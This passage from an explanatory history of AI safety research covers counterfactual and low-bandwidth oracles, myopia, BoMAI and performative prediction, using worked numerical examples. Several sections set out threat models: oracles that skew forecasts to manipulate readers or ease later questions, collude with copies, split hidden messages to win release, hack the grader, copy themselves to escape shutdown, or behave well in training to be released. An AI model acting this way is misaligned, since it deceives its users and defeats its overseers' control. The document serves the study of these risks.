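where the last term, the variance, measures how widely F is spread around m. Nobody has seen the answer, so it can't change either m or the variance. The oracle controls only (o − m)², which is zero at o = m. Its best answer is the expectation of F given that nobody reads the answer.

This is the same algebra as for a forecaster who minimises her expected quadratic loss. She could ignore the second term because her forecast didn't affect the rain. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't need to ask whether the world happens to be like that. They arrange for the score to count only in cases where it is, so the no-influence condition holds by construction, even for questions about wars and bank runs. In a later post, Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, wrote the condition down as an equation. In the notation used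 here, it says that for any two answers o and o′,

P(F | E, o) = P(F | E, o′)

provided that no information about the answer leaks out.

The proof also requires the chance of erasure to be the same whatever the oracle says. If the score is minus the squared error, the best possible reward in an erased round is zero, which the oracle gets for certain when people read its answer, so it has an incentive to be read. With Armstrong's bonus of 2016, it expects a positive reward from erasure and has an incentive not to be read. Adding a constant to the score, which makes no difference in ordinary forecasting, also changes the oracle's incentive here because it receives the constant only in erased rounds. None of this matters as long as the oracle can't influence the random device.

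### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design in a small simulation. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast raised profits, as might happen if good news attracted customers and investors. After publication, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast.

Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody heard a forecast. The counterfactual oracle's correct answer is then 6. If people read a forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 plus 0.6 times the forecast. Publishing the forecast of 6 therefore leads to earnings of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low by 1.8. The only forecast that would be accurate after publication is the fixed point, 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

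| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

Going by the table, a forecaster who learned from published forecasts would end up forecasting 10.5, without intending to raise profits. If she saw the company earn 7.8 and forecast 7.8 next time, it would earn 8.88, and each correction would remove 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5. A forecaster who learns only from erased rounds keeps seeing the company earn 6.

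Every company's published profit is 30% higher than its counterfactual forecast, so an investor could still use the forecasts to rank the companies, or multiply them by 1.3 if she knew how strongly the market reacts. Real reactions would be less uniform. If customers reacted only to some companies, even the ranking could be wrong.

As early as 2016, a commenter on *True answers from AI* described the proposal as supervised learning with the system's output hidden whenever the designers gather training data. Supervised learning is an ordinary form of machine learning in which a system learns from examples with known answers. The title of Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, also describes the proposal this way. Armstrong's "erasure" is the random choice of a round as a training example, made after the system has given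 its answer.

Dai quotes an earlier description of such a method, "counterfactual oversight". If the learner can't predict which rounds will count, it can't tell training from use, so a system that behaves well in one must behave well in the other. The example of the company that would earn 6 shows a limit of this argument, because the oracle gives the same answer in both kinds of round but the answer is accurate in only one of them.

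Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had asked Armstrong whether the design needed a utility function at all. Armstrong concluded that it didn't. A program that predicts the next observation in a sequence can receive a special signal for erasure and give its best prediction assuming that the signal has come. He also proposed comparing that prediction with the one the program makes without the signal, to see how much a forecast could influence its own outcome. For the company above, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5.

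The simulation provides little evidence about escape, because a network with 128 hidden units cannot model its readers or plan to persuade them. The simulation illustrates how a system can learn from hidden answers, which the design requires, but the claim that a far more capable machine would be safe depends on the argument about its reward.

### A short list of answers

Many useful questions don't suit the counterfactual oracle, because people have to use the answer before anyone can tell whether it was good. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the low-bandwidth oracle. People can read its answer every time, but it has to choose from a short list of answers they already think are safe. A city might ask which of four sites is best for a bridge. Whatever its goal, the oracle can only name one of the four, so it can't output a persuasive speech or a dangerous computer program.

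The low-bandwidth design drops the no-influence condition. If investors ask the oracle which of four small companies will grow fastest, and reward it if the company it names comes first, it may name the one that would gain most from the publicity. The design instead relies for safety on restricting the oracle to a list of answers. Users have to be content with any answer on the list, including one the oracle picked because naming it would make it true.

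A short list of possible answers limits what an oracle can say. Five bits can pick out one of 32 answers, and ten bits one of 1,024. Someone who wanted a ten-bit answer might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, so that neither could send a long message alone. But the oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message that led its reader to release them both. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore prefer questions that divide into parts people can check separately. The questioner can then check the first oracle's part, reward that oracle and shut it down before asking the second. This only works if each part can be checked without the others, as with a combination lock whose wheels each click when they are in the right place.

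The same danger arises with a single oracle that answers many questions. If it chooses among four answers 100 times, it sends 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of text. An oracle that maximized its total reward could give up reward on some early answers to spell out a message that increased its later rewards.

Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by requiring the tasks to be episodic, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Episodic work divides into separate episodes, and the oracle must try to maximise only the reward of the current one. They state that their designs work as long as this holds. An oracle that meets this requirement soon came to be commonly called myopic.

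The counterfactual oracle needs the requirement as much as the low-bandwidth one does. Erasure keeps an answer from affecting its own score, but people still read almost every answer, so an answer can affect the questions the oracle faces later. Suppose the chance of erasure is 1%, and a forecast that is 0.2 too high would, if people read it, settle a later yes-or-no question that is now evenly balanced. Inflating the forecast adds 0.2² to the oracle's expected squared error in an erased round, or 0.0004 on average. People read the forecast 99% of the time, and this removes an expected error of 0.25 on the later question. That question has its own 1% chance of counting, so the average reduction is about 0.0025, six times the increase.

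### What the designers have to supply

The counterfactual design secures one of the four conditions for honest answers, no-influence, and the episodic requirement simply stipulates another, myopia. The picture is more mixed for the other two, no-stakes and testability.

Under the reward formula, the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, because their actions can't raise its reward above zero. But this assumes that the trained oracle's goal is exactly what the formula rewards. The 2016 commenter who compared the design to supervised learning noted that it reveals the beliefs only of a learner trained for this objective, not those of an arbitrary machine. And when erasure is rare, even a small error in the learned goal can distort forecasts. An oracle might, for example, come out of training with a slight preference for high forecasts, equivalent to 0.002 in extra reward for each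 unit by which it overstates the truth. Under the quadratic rule, it would exaggerate by 0.001 if every forecast were scored, but by 0.1 if only 1% were. More frequent erasure would reduce the exaggeration, but people would then lose more of the answers they asked for.

Testability requires an automatic system that measures F and computes the score without letting anyone see the answer. If anyone looks at a hidden ten-year forecast before the ten years are up, the erased round is no longer free of its influence. The oracle must also be unable to manipulate the grader, which is easier to believe when the grader is a program that subtracts one number from another than when it reads an essay and judges whether it is helpful. A commenter on Dai's post still thought a secure grader was a lot to assume.

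The designers must also be able to shut the oracle down. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* questions whether they could, since the machine first needs time to think and train, and a sufficiently intelligent one might preserve a copy of itself elsewhere. Giving zero reward for read answers does not protect against this, because the oracle still gets a reward in erased rounds. A machine that could break out without a reader's help would therefore still have a reason to seize the grader.

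Other oracles can also undo the no-influence condition. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the company that would earn 6, and each has its own random device. The second oracle's answer usually remains when the first's disappears. If the second has published 6, the company earns 7.8, and the first oracle learns to predict 7.8. The second then learns from that forecast, and both climb towards 10.5. This can happen without either oracle knowing about the other, though oracles that reason about each other could also coordinate on purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call for specific precautions when people use more than one. The firms in this example would have to share a random device, so that both answers disappeared together.

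### Questions it can no longer answer

A counterfactual oracle can't predict what inflation will be after a central bank publishes the oracle's forecast, because the forecast is for a month in which nobody published it. It also can't be trusted to recommend a cure for a disease, because in an erased round nobody reads the recommendation or tries the cure, so there is no result to grade. A low-bandwidth oracle could choose among a few treatments that doctors already consider safe, but it couldn't describe a new one.

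The old objection about people depending on a predictor also applies. A commenter on *An Oracle standard trick* imagined asking an oracle what a country's enemies would do, and getting an answer about what they would do after the country's defences had fallen into chaos because it had no oracle. The 2018 design reduces this problem because people can lose one answer without losing the others. The problem remains serious when that answer is important enough.

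For warnings, however, the counterfactual answer is often the one people want. Suppose a dam has a 30% chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast, and a 1% chance if engineers hear the 30% figure and repair the dam. An oracle designed to be right after publication would have to forecast 1%, but the engineers might then leave the dam alone. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 30%, which prompts the repairs that make the forecast wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this case for the design, arguing that predictions of future risks ought to be self-defeating.

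It also proposes a variant in which erasure happens only in the "planning world", the model the machine uses to work out its answer. People can then read every answer, and nobody has to leave a dam unrepaired in order to score one. But the machine must predict from its model alone what would happen if nobody read its answer, because there are no real erased rounds to learn from.

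## Myopia is recognized as a condition of honesty, 2019–2021

In 2018 Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that an oracle would care only about the reward of its current episode. Over the next three years, writers on AI safety asked what that assumption meant and whether training could make it true. They came to call this property myopia, a word economists already used for traders who ignore their later trades. LessWrong's *Myopia* index lists ten posts from 2019 and only one earlier post, which is about personal motivation.

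Suppose an oracle scored by quadratic loss is asked today whether a storm will hit a port, and tomorrow whether the ferry will sail on Friday. It believes the chance of the storm hitting is 0.7. If it honestly reports 0.7, the ferry company is undecided and the chance of a sailing is 50%. If it reports 0.9, the company cancels most of its bookings and the chance falls to 10%, which makes tomorrow's question much easier.

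| Report today | Expected loss today | Expected loss tomorrow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The exaggeration adds 0.04 to the oracle's loss today and takes 0.16 off its loss tomorrow. If the oracle multiplies tomorrow's loss by a weight w, it does better to exaggerate whenever 0.16w is more than 0.04, that is, when w is above 0.25. An oracle that gives tomorrow's loss that much weight will lie even though the scoring rule is strictly proper on both days, today's forecast has no effect on the storm, and people will observe both outcomes.

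An oracle with w = 0 reports honestly on the storm, but it may still do harm when a forecast affects its own outcome. Suppose people ask it about a run on a bank, and two forecasts would prove accurate once published: 0.5, which leaves depositors uneasy, and 0.98, which frightens nearly all of them. The expected losses are 0.25 and about 0.02, so an oracle that minimizes only today's loss publishes 0.98. To prevent this, the designers would need an oracle that also ignores the effect of its answer on the outcome. Some writers called this property "myopia" as well, and much of the discussion in 2019 was about distinguishing it from ignoring future losses.

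### Predictions that confirm themselves

Armstrong spent much of 2019 studying fixed points, which he called self-confirming predictions. Simon and others had asked in 1954 whether such predictions exist, but Armstrong worried about what they might lead to.

*Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million, but first asks the charity to predict the gift. He then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If he instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The sum he originally meant to give doesn't affect either result, and adjusting the prediction by a penny instead of a pound would have the same effect.

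Armstrong admits that few donors behave like this. He thought large effects were more likely when a prediction suggests a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If it answers zero, he assumes that it has foreseen some disaster and closes the company, which then makes no profit. If it answers $10 million, he puts all his money into the one risky project that could earn that much. A stranger possibility is that it predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. If the owner splits the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5 and so on, and replaces each number with the matching letter of the alphabet, he gets SUPERINT, a hint that he should build a superintelligence, which could then make the prediction come true.

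A commenter objected that a simple predictor would never find such answers, since nothing like them appears in its past data. Armstrong replied that it might find them gradually. People already adjust a little to ordinary forecasts, so a predictor could learn which ordinary forecasts confirm themselves best and become skilled at steering its readers.

Armstrong also ran a simulation in which an oracle repeatedly predicted a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depended on the prediction. The simulation had two fixed points, −2 and 4, where the expected outcome equaled the prediction. Outcomes varied far more near 4, so the expected squared error was 16 at 4 and 1 at −2. Armstrong also added a way to cheat at 2.5, where the error was zero, to represent hacking the grader or tricking a reader.

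| Oracle | How it chose its prediction | Where it settled |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its own influence | Average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest |
| Low-bandwidth | Best of 11 whole numbers | −2 or −3, about equally often |
| High-bandwidth | Best of 101 numbers, 0.1 apart | 2.5, the cheat |
| Counterfactual | Average of outcomes in erased rounds | 1 |

Each outcome depended only on the latest prediction, so no oracle could gain by planning ahead. The oracles differed in how they handled their influence on the current outcome. The unaware oracle's predictions still shifted the outcomes, which shifted its average, and it ended with a higher loss than it had while it was still learning. The high-bandwidth oracle took its influence into account and found the cheat. The counterfactual oracle settled on predicting the outcome that occurs when an erasure replaces its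 prediction with zero, so the cheat did not help it. Armstrong noted that in a more general setting this oracle would also have to be episodic.

### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, May 2019) proposed a "boxed myopic" agent called BoMAI. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. BoMAI chooses its text to maximise the reward for the current episode. By the time anything it wrote can affect the outside world, it has already received all of that reward, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

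BoMAI's room and its indifference to later episodes guard against different problems. The operator would still carry a storm forecast out of the room, and that forecast could still make the ferry question easier. Only the indifference to later episodes removes the incentive to exaggerate the storm for that purpose. The room addresses the bank case, because a machine that receives its reward before anyone outside has heard its forecast can't raise that reward by starting a run on the bank.

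BoMAI is myopic by definition. It selects the text with the highest expected reward in the current episode, according to the world model to which it assigns the highest probability, so its designers don't have to rely on training to produce the right goal. A human mentor chooses the text in some episodes, which become rarer as BoMAI learns. Cohen and his co-authors prove that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But nobody can build it, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

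The argument also requires BoMAI to model its room correctly. A false model might fit every reward so far and still imply that events outside, after the door opens, can change the reward for the current episode. In a longer version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) restrict how much information a model can store, so that BoMAI finds such false models less plausible. With a further formal assumption, they show that BoMAI eventually learns that nothing it does outside will affect its reward, but the theorem does not guarantee this for the early episodes.

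Sealing the room also makes it hard to use a scoring rule. Nobody can check a forecast against later events before the operator leaves, so the reward depends on what the operator thinks of the answer. Christiano objected that the machine would give answers that look good to a person but may not be good. Cohen responded that he had first planned an oracle whose reward came from the operator's forecasts. The operator would read the oracle's answer, receive a randomly chosen question about the world, and make a prediction before leaving. Someone would later score the prediction against events. In every model available to the machine, its answer would have no effect on those events, so the no-influence condition would hold in its beliefs, whether or not it held in fact.

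Cohen saw that this plan depended on the choice of scoring rule. If the questions asked whether various chemicals would block a protein, the obvious rule might lead the machine to tell the operator to always answer no, since most chemicals wouldn't. He expected a better rule to produce useful information, but he did not specify one and had little confidence in the details.

### Making the next question easier

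That summer Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to his two kinds of oracle. In the rules, set out in *Contest* (2019), he repeated the episodic requirement of 2018 and explained that it was meant to avoid incentives for longer-term manipulation.

Wei Dai won the prize for counterfactual oracles with entries that used an oracle to speed up difficult human work. In one, the oracle predicts the best posts that would appear on a research forum in a future period if nobody read its answer. Researchers could then read those posts early. Dai thought this would be fairly safe, because people would see only the sort of posts they would have written themselves.

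Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, submitted the entry most relevant to myopia. In an erased round, a person would answer the question instead and could ask the same oracle about parts of it. A program would then score the oracle's hidden answer by how closely it matched the person's. Dai asked whether the oracle might answer the smaller questions in a way that made the person's final answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that it would have no reason to if it aimed only to score well on the current question. If it aimed at more than that, he said, the problem would arise even without smaller questions, because an oracle answering question 1 would have an incentive to bring about an easier question 2.

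This is the same problem as in the storm and ferry example. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined that a machine might fill the universe with easy questions, but Christiano's version needs only two questions and an oracle that anyone might have built by training it with a proper scoring rule.

Hubinger then tried to change the loss to remove the incentive to coordinate. He reduced the loss on each answer by the average loss on the other answers in the same group, which made the losses add up to zero. An oracle that tried to minimize the total would then gain nothing by making the other answers easier. But he saw that the correction was artificial. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in whatever direction would have reduced the loss on the answer it has just given. The subtracted amount does not depend on that answer, so training would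 produce the same network with or without the correction. Hubinger concluded that gradient descent does not distinguish between a system that optimizes for one episode and a system that optimizes for all of them.

Forecasters had long known that adding a term that doesn't depend on the report leaves a proper scoring rule proper. Hubinger had found that the same fact limits designers, who can't use such a term to control which episodes a network optimizes for, because changing the term doesn't change the training.

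Christiano doubted arguments that a system trying to get a high reward will be honest because honesty earns the highest reward. A trained system might not be trying to get a high reward at all, so he wanted to know which systems a training method could produce and which of them it would select. Dai asked whether this was an objection to the contest, which seemed to invite entrants to reason from incentives, and Christiano agreed that it was an objection to that kind of reasoning. Armstrong gave Christiano $50 of the prize money for his criticism of Hubinger's idea and said it had helped him understand both his own approach and Christiano's.

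### How training might produce a myopic predictor

In *Partial Agency* (September 2019), Demski argued that ordinary training might favour myopia without anyone intending it. He credited the idea to Hubinger, who had written in August about keeping machines open to correction.

If a neural network learns by gradient descent while answering the storm and ferry questions, training after the storm weakens whatever led it to exaggerate, because the exaggeration added 0.04 to its loss. After the ferry question, training strengthens whatever led the network to give a sailing a low probability. The parts of the network that made the ferry question easy get no credit unless they are also the parts that answered it. Demski compares the parts that only answered it to parasites, which benefit from the manipulation without doing the work. Over time the manipulation should disappear, although the network's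 total loss would be lower if it continued.

Many reinforcement learning methods instead credit a reward to earlier actions, so they can strengthen an exaggeration on Monday because of a reward it led to on Tuesday. Demski thought that a predictor trained without such credit is less accurate than it could be, and that this is good because people want its beliefs to fit the world and don't want it to change the world to match them.

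He called his intuitions very rough and asked whether anyone could formalize the argument. He also saw that the argument does not cover a network that has developed its own goals. Such a network could give myopic answers throughout training while caring about outcomes much further in the future.

Dai raised a different difficulty, that the network might learn the goal of minimizing the number stored in the computer's memory as its loss. For a long time, the best way to do this would be to answer well. But a capable enough network might find an answer that exploits a software flaw, takes over the computer and overwrites the number. That network would still be perfectly myopic, because its only goal would be a low loss on the current question. Hubinger thought training was unlikely to produce so complicated a goal, since the network would need a detailed model of its own computer to represent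 it. Dai replied that if the training data were varied enough, simpler goals would do less well, so long training might eventually favour the complicated one.

### What the word covered

Demski had assumed that caring only about the current answer was the same as changing only one's beliefs. After Dai's comment, he agreed that the two were different and that myopia might be the weaker condition.

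Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, posted on October 15, 2019, depicts an argument among people who have built a prediction machine. An intern points out that several different predictions might each come true if the machine made them, so it will have to choose. A mathematician answers that the machine does not search for such predictions. Training only moves its answers towards what it has observed, and they may cycle without settling. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader who can make a surprising event happen profits by betting on it first. Shi and colleagues had analysed that danger in 2009. By the end, an engineer is arguing that the machine might maximise its errors. Demski later explained that he had not meant any of the characters to be right, because the subject is so complicated.

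Four days later he offered a definition. For each decision n and each reward i, let

fₙ(i)

be how much the nth decision values the ith reward. An ordinary long-term planner values Tuesday's reward by the same amount on Monday as on Tuesday, so the weight depends only on i. Demski called an objective myopic if the weight also depends on which decision is being made. The extreme case, "absolute" myopia, gives a weight of 1 to the decision's own reward and 0 to every other. In the ferry example the oracle's first answer gives weight 1 to today's score and w to tomorrow's, and absolute myopia means w = 0.

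Demski then explained that this stops a predictor from giving up some accuracy on one answer to gain more on another, but doesn't stop it from choosing a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the reward for that comes from the same answer. He distinguished the two problems more clearly than any other writer in this discussion, about fifteen months after Armstrong and O'Rourke had used erasure to deal with one and assumed the other away.

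He also distinguished being myopic from working in separate episodes. If questions are unrelated, an oracle that cares about all its scores gains nothing by lying now, so its honesty is no evidence that it is myopic. An oracle can also remember everything from earlier episodes and still care only about the current one. Ord's reset erases the oracle's memory of the past, which is different from making it indifferent to future scores.

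Hubinger wanted a stricter condition. He distinguished goals about the state of the world, the machine's own experience, and its output alone, and thought that only the last kind might be safe. A machine with such a goal would try to give the best prediction without considering the prediction's effects. Demski objected that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by giving each output the value of its expected consequences. Hubinger agreed, and said he meant a goal that does not depend on the output's consequences. He accepted that this machine could still make self-fulfilling predictions, but he was less worried by a machine that made them by accident than by one that chose them on purpose.

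One reader complained that the post defining myopia had left him more confused about the term. Demski answered five months later that he had been using it to refer to a group of related things, and that any definition, including his own, was likely to be too hasty.

### Training that only looks myopic

By 2020, AI safety researchers had proposed training AI systems on the feedback for a single step at a time, hoping the systems would not learn to scheme over longer periods. Richard Ngo criticised these proposals that July in *Arguments against myopic training*.

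Suppose a supervisor trains a machine to play chess by grading each move as soon as the machine makes it. For the machine to learn to play well, each grade must reflect how much the move improves the chances of winning. The machine earns only the grade for its current move, but it has to look many moves ahead to predict that grade. Ngo concluded that one-step training need not produce a machine that thinks only one step ahead. This training also makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to judge each move's long-term effects when grading it.

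This is a stronger objection to a supervisor's approval than to a scoring rule. The quadratic loss on a forecast of rain depends only on the forecast and whether it rains, so nobody has to consider later consequences to calculate it. But Ngo's distinction between how people train a machine and how it thinks applies to oracles too. An oracle could have any of many goals and still get a low loss on each forecast. Hubinger had already noted that an oracle that cares about its copies' rewards could look nearly identical in training to one that cares only about its own.

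Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, later made the same distinction with a numerical example. Pressing a button gives a machine 1 point of reward in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic machine always presses it. Over 100 episodes, a machine that always presses scores −890 and one that never presses scores 0. A machine that refrains is therefore giving up immediate reward for later reward, as it would be if it behaved well in training in order to be released.

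David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike had tested learning systems on a problem of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Their test resembled a prisoner's dilemma between a learner at one step and the same learner at the next. Defecting always brought more immediate reward, but cooperating improved the reward available at the next step. The learners were meant to consider only immediate reward, so a learner that mostly cooperated failed the test.

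Some did fail, and one cause was population-based training, in which several learners run side by side and the designers periodically replace those with poor results with copies of those with good ones. With the button, each learner's own training rewards pressing, but the replacements depend on results over many episodes, where a learner that never presses does best. Population-based training therefore adds a second, slower kind of selection that is not myopic.

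Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed too, even without a population. The button example suggests how. A learner gets 1 − 10 = −9 per episode during a run of pressing and 0 during a run of refraining. If it can't observe what it did in the previous episode, it may record these numbers as the values of pressing and refraining, although pressing always adds 1 to the current reward, and so it refrains without having planned anything.

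Krueger and his co-authors remedied this by repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment. When a learner presses the button, the penalty then falls on whichever learner replaces it, so learners that refrain no longer do better than the rest. With this change, both methods passed the test. In a second experiment, a simulated website recommended articles to users, whose interests and loyalty depended on what it showed them. Strong population-based training improved its results partly by changing the users.

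An earlier discussion of Demski's definition had touched on why swapping works. A reader suggested that evolutionary methods, which also select whole systems, would favour a system that made later questions easier. Demski replied that if the whole population faces the same later questions, every member benefits equally, so the system that made them easier gains no advantage. The reader withdrew the argument. Selection of this kind threatens myopia when each learner faces the results of its own actions. This could happen with a commercial forecasting system if its owner gave each version its own customers and kept the one with the best record.

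In the discussion of *Open Problems with Myopia*, Hubinger pointed to Krueger's tests as a sign that myopia is hard to instil by rewarding behaviour. He thought this might be impossible without a better understanding of what training tends to produce, and that people would probably need to look inside a system to see how it reached its answers.

### Deals between episodes

Even an oracle that gives no weight to tomorrow might exaggerate if it reasons about other oracles like itself. Suppose each day in a long series brings a new question. The question is an even bet, on which an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.25, unless yesterday's oracle exaggerated. In that case the odds are 9 to 1 and the expected loss of an honest forecast is 0.09. Exaggerating adds 0.04 to the expected loss. Today's oracle can't change what happened yesterday, but if it believes that yesterday's oracle reasoned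 exactly as it does, it may treat its own decision as evidence about the earlier one. It then expects a loss of 0.25 if it is honest and 0.13 if it exaggerates.

Xu and Hubinger describe the same problem using the button and call the reasoning superrationality, a term for cooperating because others who think alike will cooperate too. The machine loses 1 by not pressing, but it takes its own restraint as a sign that its predecessor didn't press either, which is worth 10. Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. If pressing the button takes 10 from every machine after the thousandth episode, a machine that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that point will refrain for its own sake.

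Armstrong had met a version of this in his contest. An entrant called cousin_it proposed that if an oracle's answer were erased, its users would spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle's job would be to predict that message. cousin_it then realized that if a hostile AI arose during the week, it could write the message itself, and the oracle would deliver it to people in the present. With overlapping oracles, such messages could come from decades ahead. He decided that oracles able to give long answers should not be used at all.

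Armstrong called the concern very worthwhile, but answered that an erasure would itself warn people, who could then act to prevent a chain of messages. Cousin_it came to agree that people could break the chain by waiting N days after an erasure before using any oracle with a range of N days, and could insure themselves against the cost. Armstrong conceded that a hostile AI could still reach back a single step. Dai added that the AI would also have to be willing to accept a loss in its own world to gain power in one where the erasure never happened.

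The contest rules already discouraged entrants from running several oracles on one problem without explaining why this would be safe. Later in 2019 Armstrong acknowledged that superrational cooperation would break both of his designs. Low-bandwidth oracles could split a dangerous message between them, as he and O'Rourke had warned, and counterfactual oracles could help one another in the rounds where people read the answers. To fix this, he considered having each oracle predict a world in which no other oracles exist. He also looked for ways to make oracles turn down all such deals.

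Xu and Hubinger list that work as a possible route to what they half-jokingly call "dumb decision theory". A machine that followed it would always betray copies of itself, never keep a bargain with its past or future versions, and never consider which episode it was in. Causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, meets most of these requirements. A machine that uses it would not exaggerate today because yesterday's oracle probably did. But machines that accept such bargains often do better than machines that refuse them, so a causal reasoner that could rewrite its own program would have a reason to become one that accepts them.

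## Forecasts that change what they forecast, 2020–2024

An oracle that cares only about its current score, and makes no bargains with its copies, can still have a reason to lie. Suppose a ticket agency publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a concert will sell out. A high forecast makes people hurry to buy, so if the oracle reports r, the concert sells out with probability

p(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r

The only accurate forecast is the fixed point, 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. But the oracle can score better by reporting a different probability.

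| Report r | Probability p that follows | Squared error, (r − p)² | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Expected quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1r, which is lowest at r = 1. The oracle therefore announces that the concert is certain to sell out, although it believes the chance is only 80%.

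The oracle answers only one question here, so making it indifferent to later scores changes nothing. It would also have to ignore how its answer affects the outcome, a separate property that some writers in 2019 had called myopia too.

### Optimal and stable predictions

Machine learning researchers also studied this problem, which Juan Perdomo and three co-authors named performative prediction in 2020. Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast that leads to a lockdown, which reduces cases.

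Perdomo and his co-authors distinguished two goals. A prediction is performatively optimal if it gets the best score when its own influence is counted. It is performatively stable if it gets the best score against the outcomes it leads to, taking those outcomes as given. In the concert example, a report of 1 is optimal and a report of 0.6 is stable. The report of 1 is not stable because it leads to a probability of 0.8, and if that probability stayed fixed, the best report would be 0.8.

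Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon looked for in 1954. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan used a model of yes-or-no forecasts to show that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues treated the problem more generally.

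McCarthy's two-page note of 1956, one of the oldest papers on scoring rules, explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Its theorem therefore did not cover events that the forecast itself could change.

### How far the best report can stray

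Oesterheld and colleagues first proved that switching to another strictly proper rule does not remove the problem. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they constructed a world in which that point is the only accurate forecast but another report scores better.

The argument starts from a world in which whatever the oracle says comes true. Every report is then accurate, but some score higher than others, because the score for an honest report follows a strictly convex curve. The argument then changes the world slightly, so that only one report is accurate. If the change is small enough, a report that scored higher than this one before the change still does.

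They also showed that such cases are typical. If the oracle's influence is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that a fixed point is the best report is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. This is because a small misreport adds very little to the loss, which is also why small bribes are effective against proper scoring rules. If the oracle raises its forecast for the concert from 0.6 to 0.61, the probability rises to 0.605. The misreport adds only 0.000025 to the squared error but reduces the loss from uncertainty by about 0.001.

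The 2023 paper grew out of a forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, which compares the oracle to a trader. One version of the quadratic rule gives a report of r the score 2ry − r², where y is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting r is like buying 2r shares, each worth 1 if the concert sells out, at prices that rise from 0 to r. An oracle that reports 0.6 holds 1.2 shares. If it raises its report to 0.7, it buys another 0.2 shares at an average price of 0.65. The higher report raises the probability of a sellout from 0.6 to 0.65, so the new shares are worth what they cost, but the shares it already held gain 0.06 in total. The score therefore gives the oracle a stake in the concert selling out, even if it had no outside interest in the concert.

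The size of the misreport depends on the rule. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

r − p(r) = p′(r) × g′(r) / g″(r)

where p′(r) measures how strongly the report moves the probability, and g is the convex curve behind the scoring rule. The error grows with the steepness of the curve, g′(r), because a steep curve rewards the oracle for moving the probability. It shrinks as the curve bends more sharply, because lies then cost more. One reader of the post thought that a similar trade-off might explain why people are overconfident, if confidence makes them more likely to succeed.

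For the quadratic loss, g′(r)/g″(r) is r − ½, so the error is at most half the strength of the influence. For the logarithmic rule, it is at most about 0.22 times the strength. In the concert example, the strength is 0.5 and the equation for the quadratic loss has no solution, so the oracle reports 1. With weaker influence, such as p(r) = 0.48 + 0.2r, the fixed point is still 0.6, but the best report is about 0.63 and the resulting probability is about 0.61.

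### A repair that works for two outcomes

The designer can make the error as small as she likes by using the curve g(r) = e^(Kr) with a large K, because g′(r)/g″(r) is then 1/K everywhere. For the original concert, with p(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, the best reports are as follows.

| Scoring rule | Best report | Probability that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
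| Exponential, K = 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Exponential, K = 100 | 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.005 |

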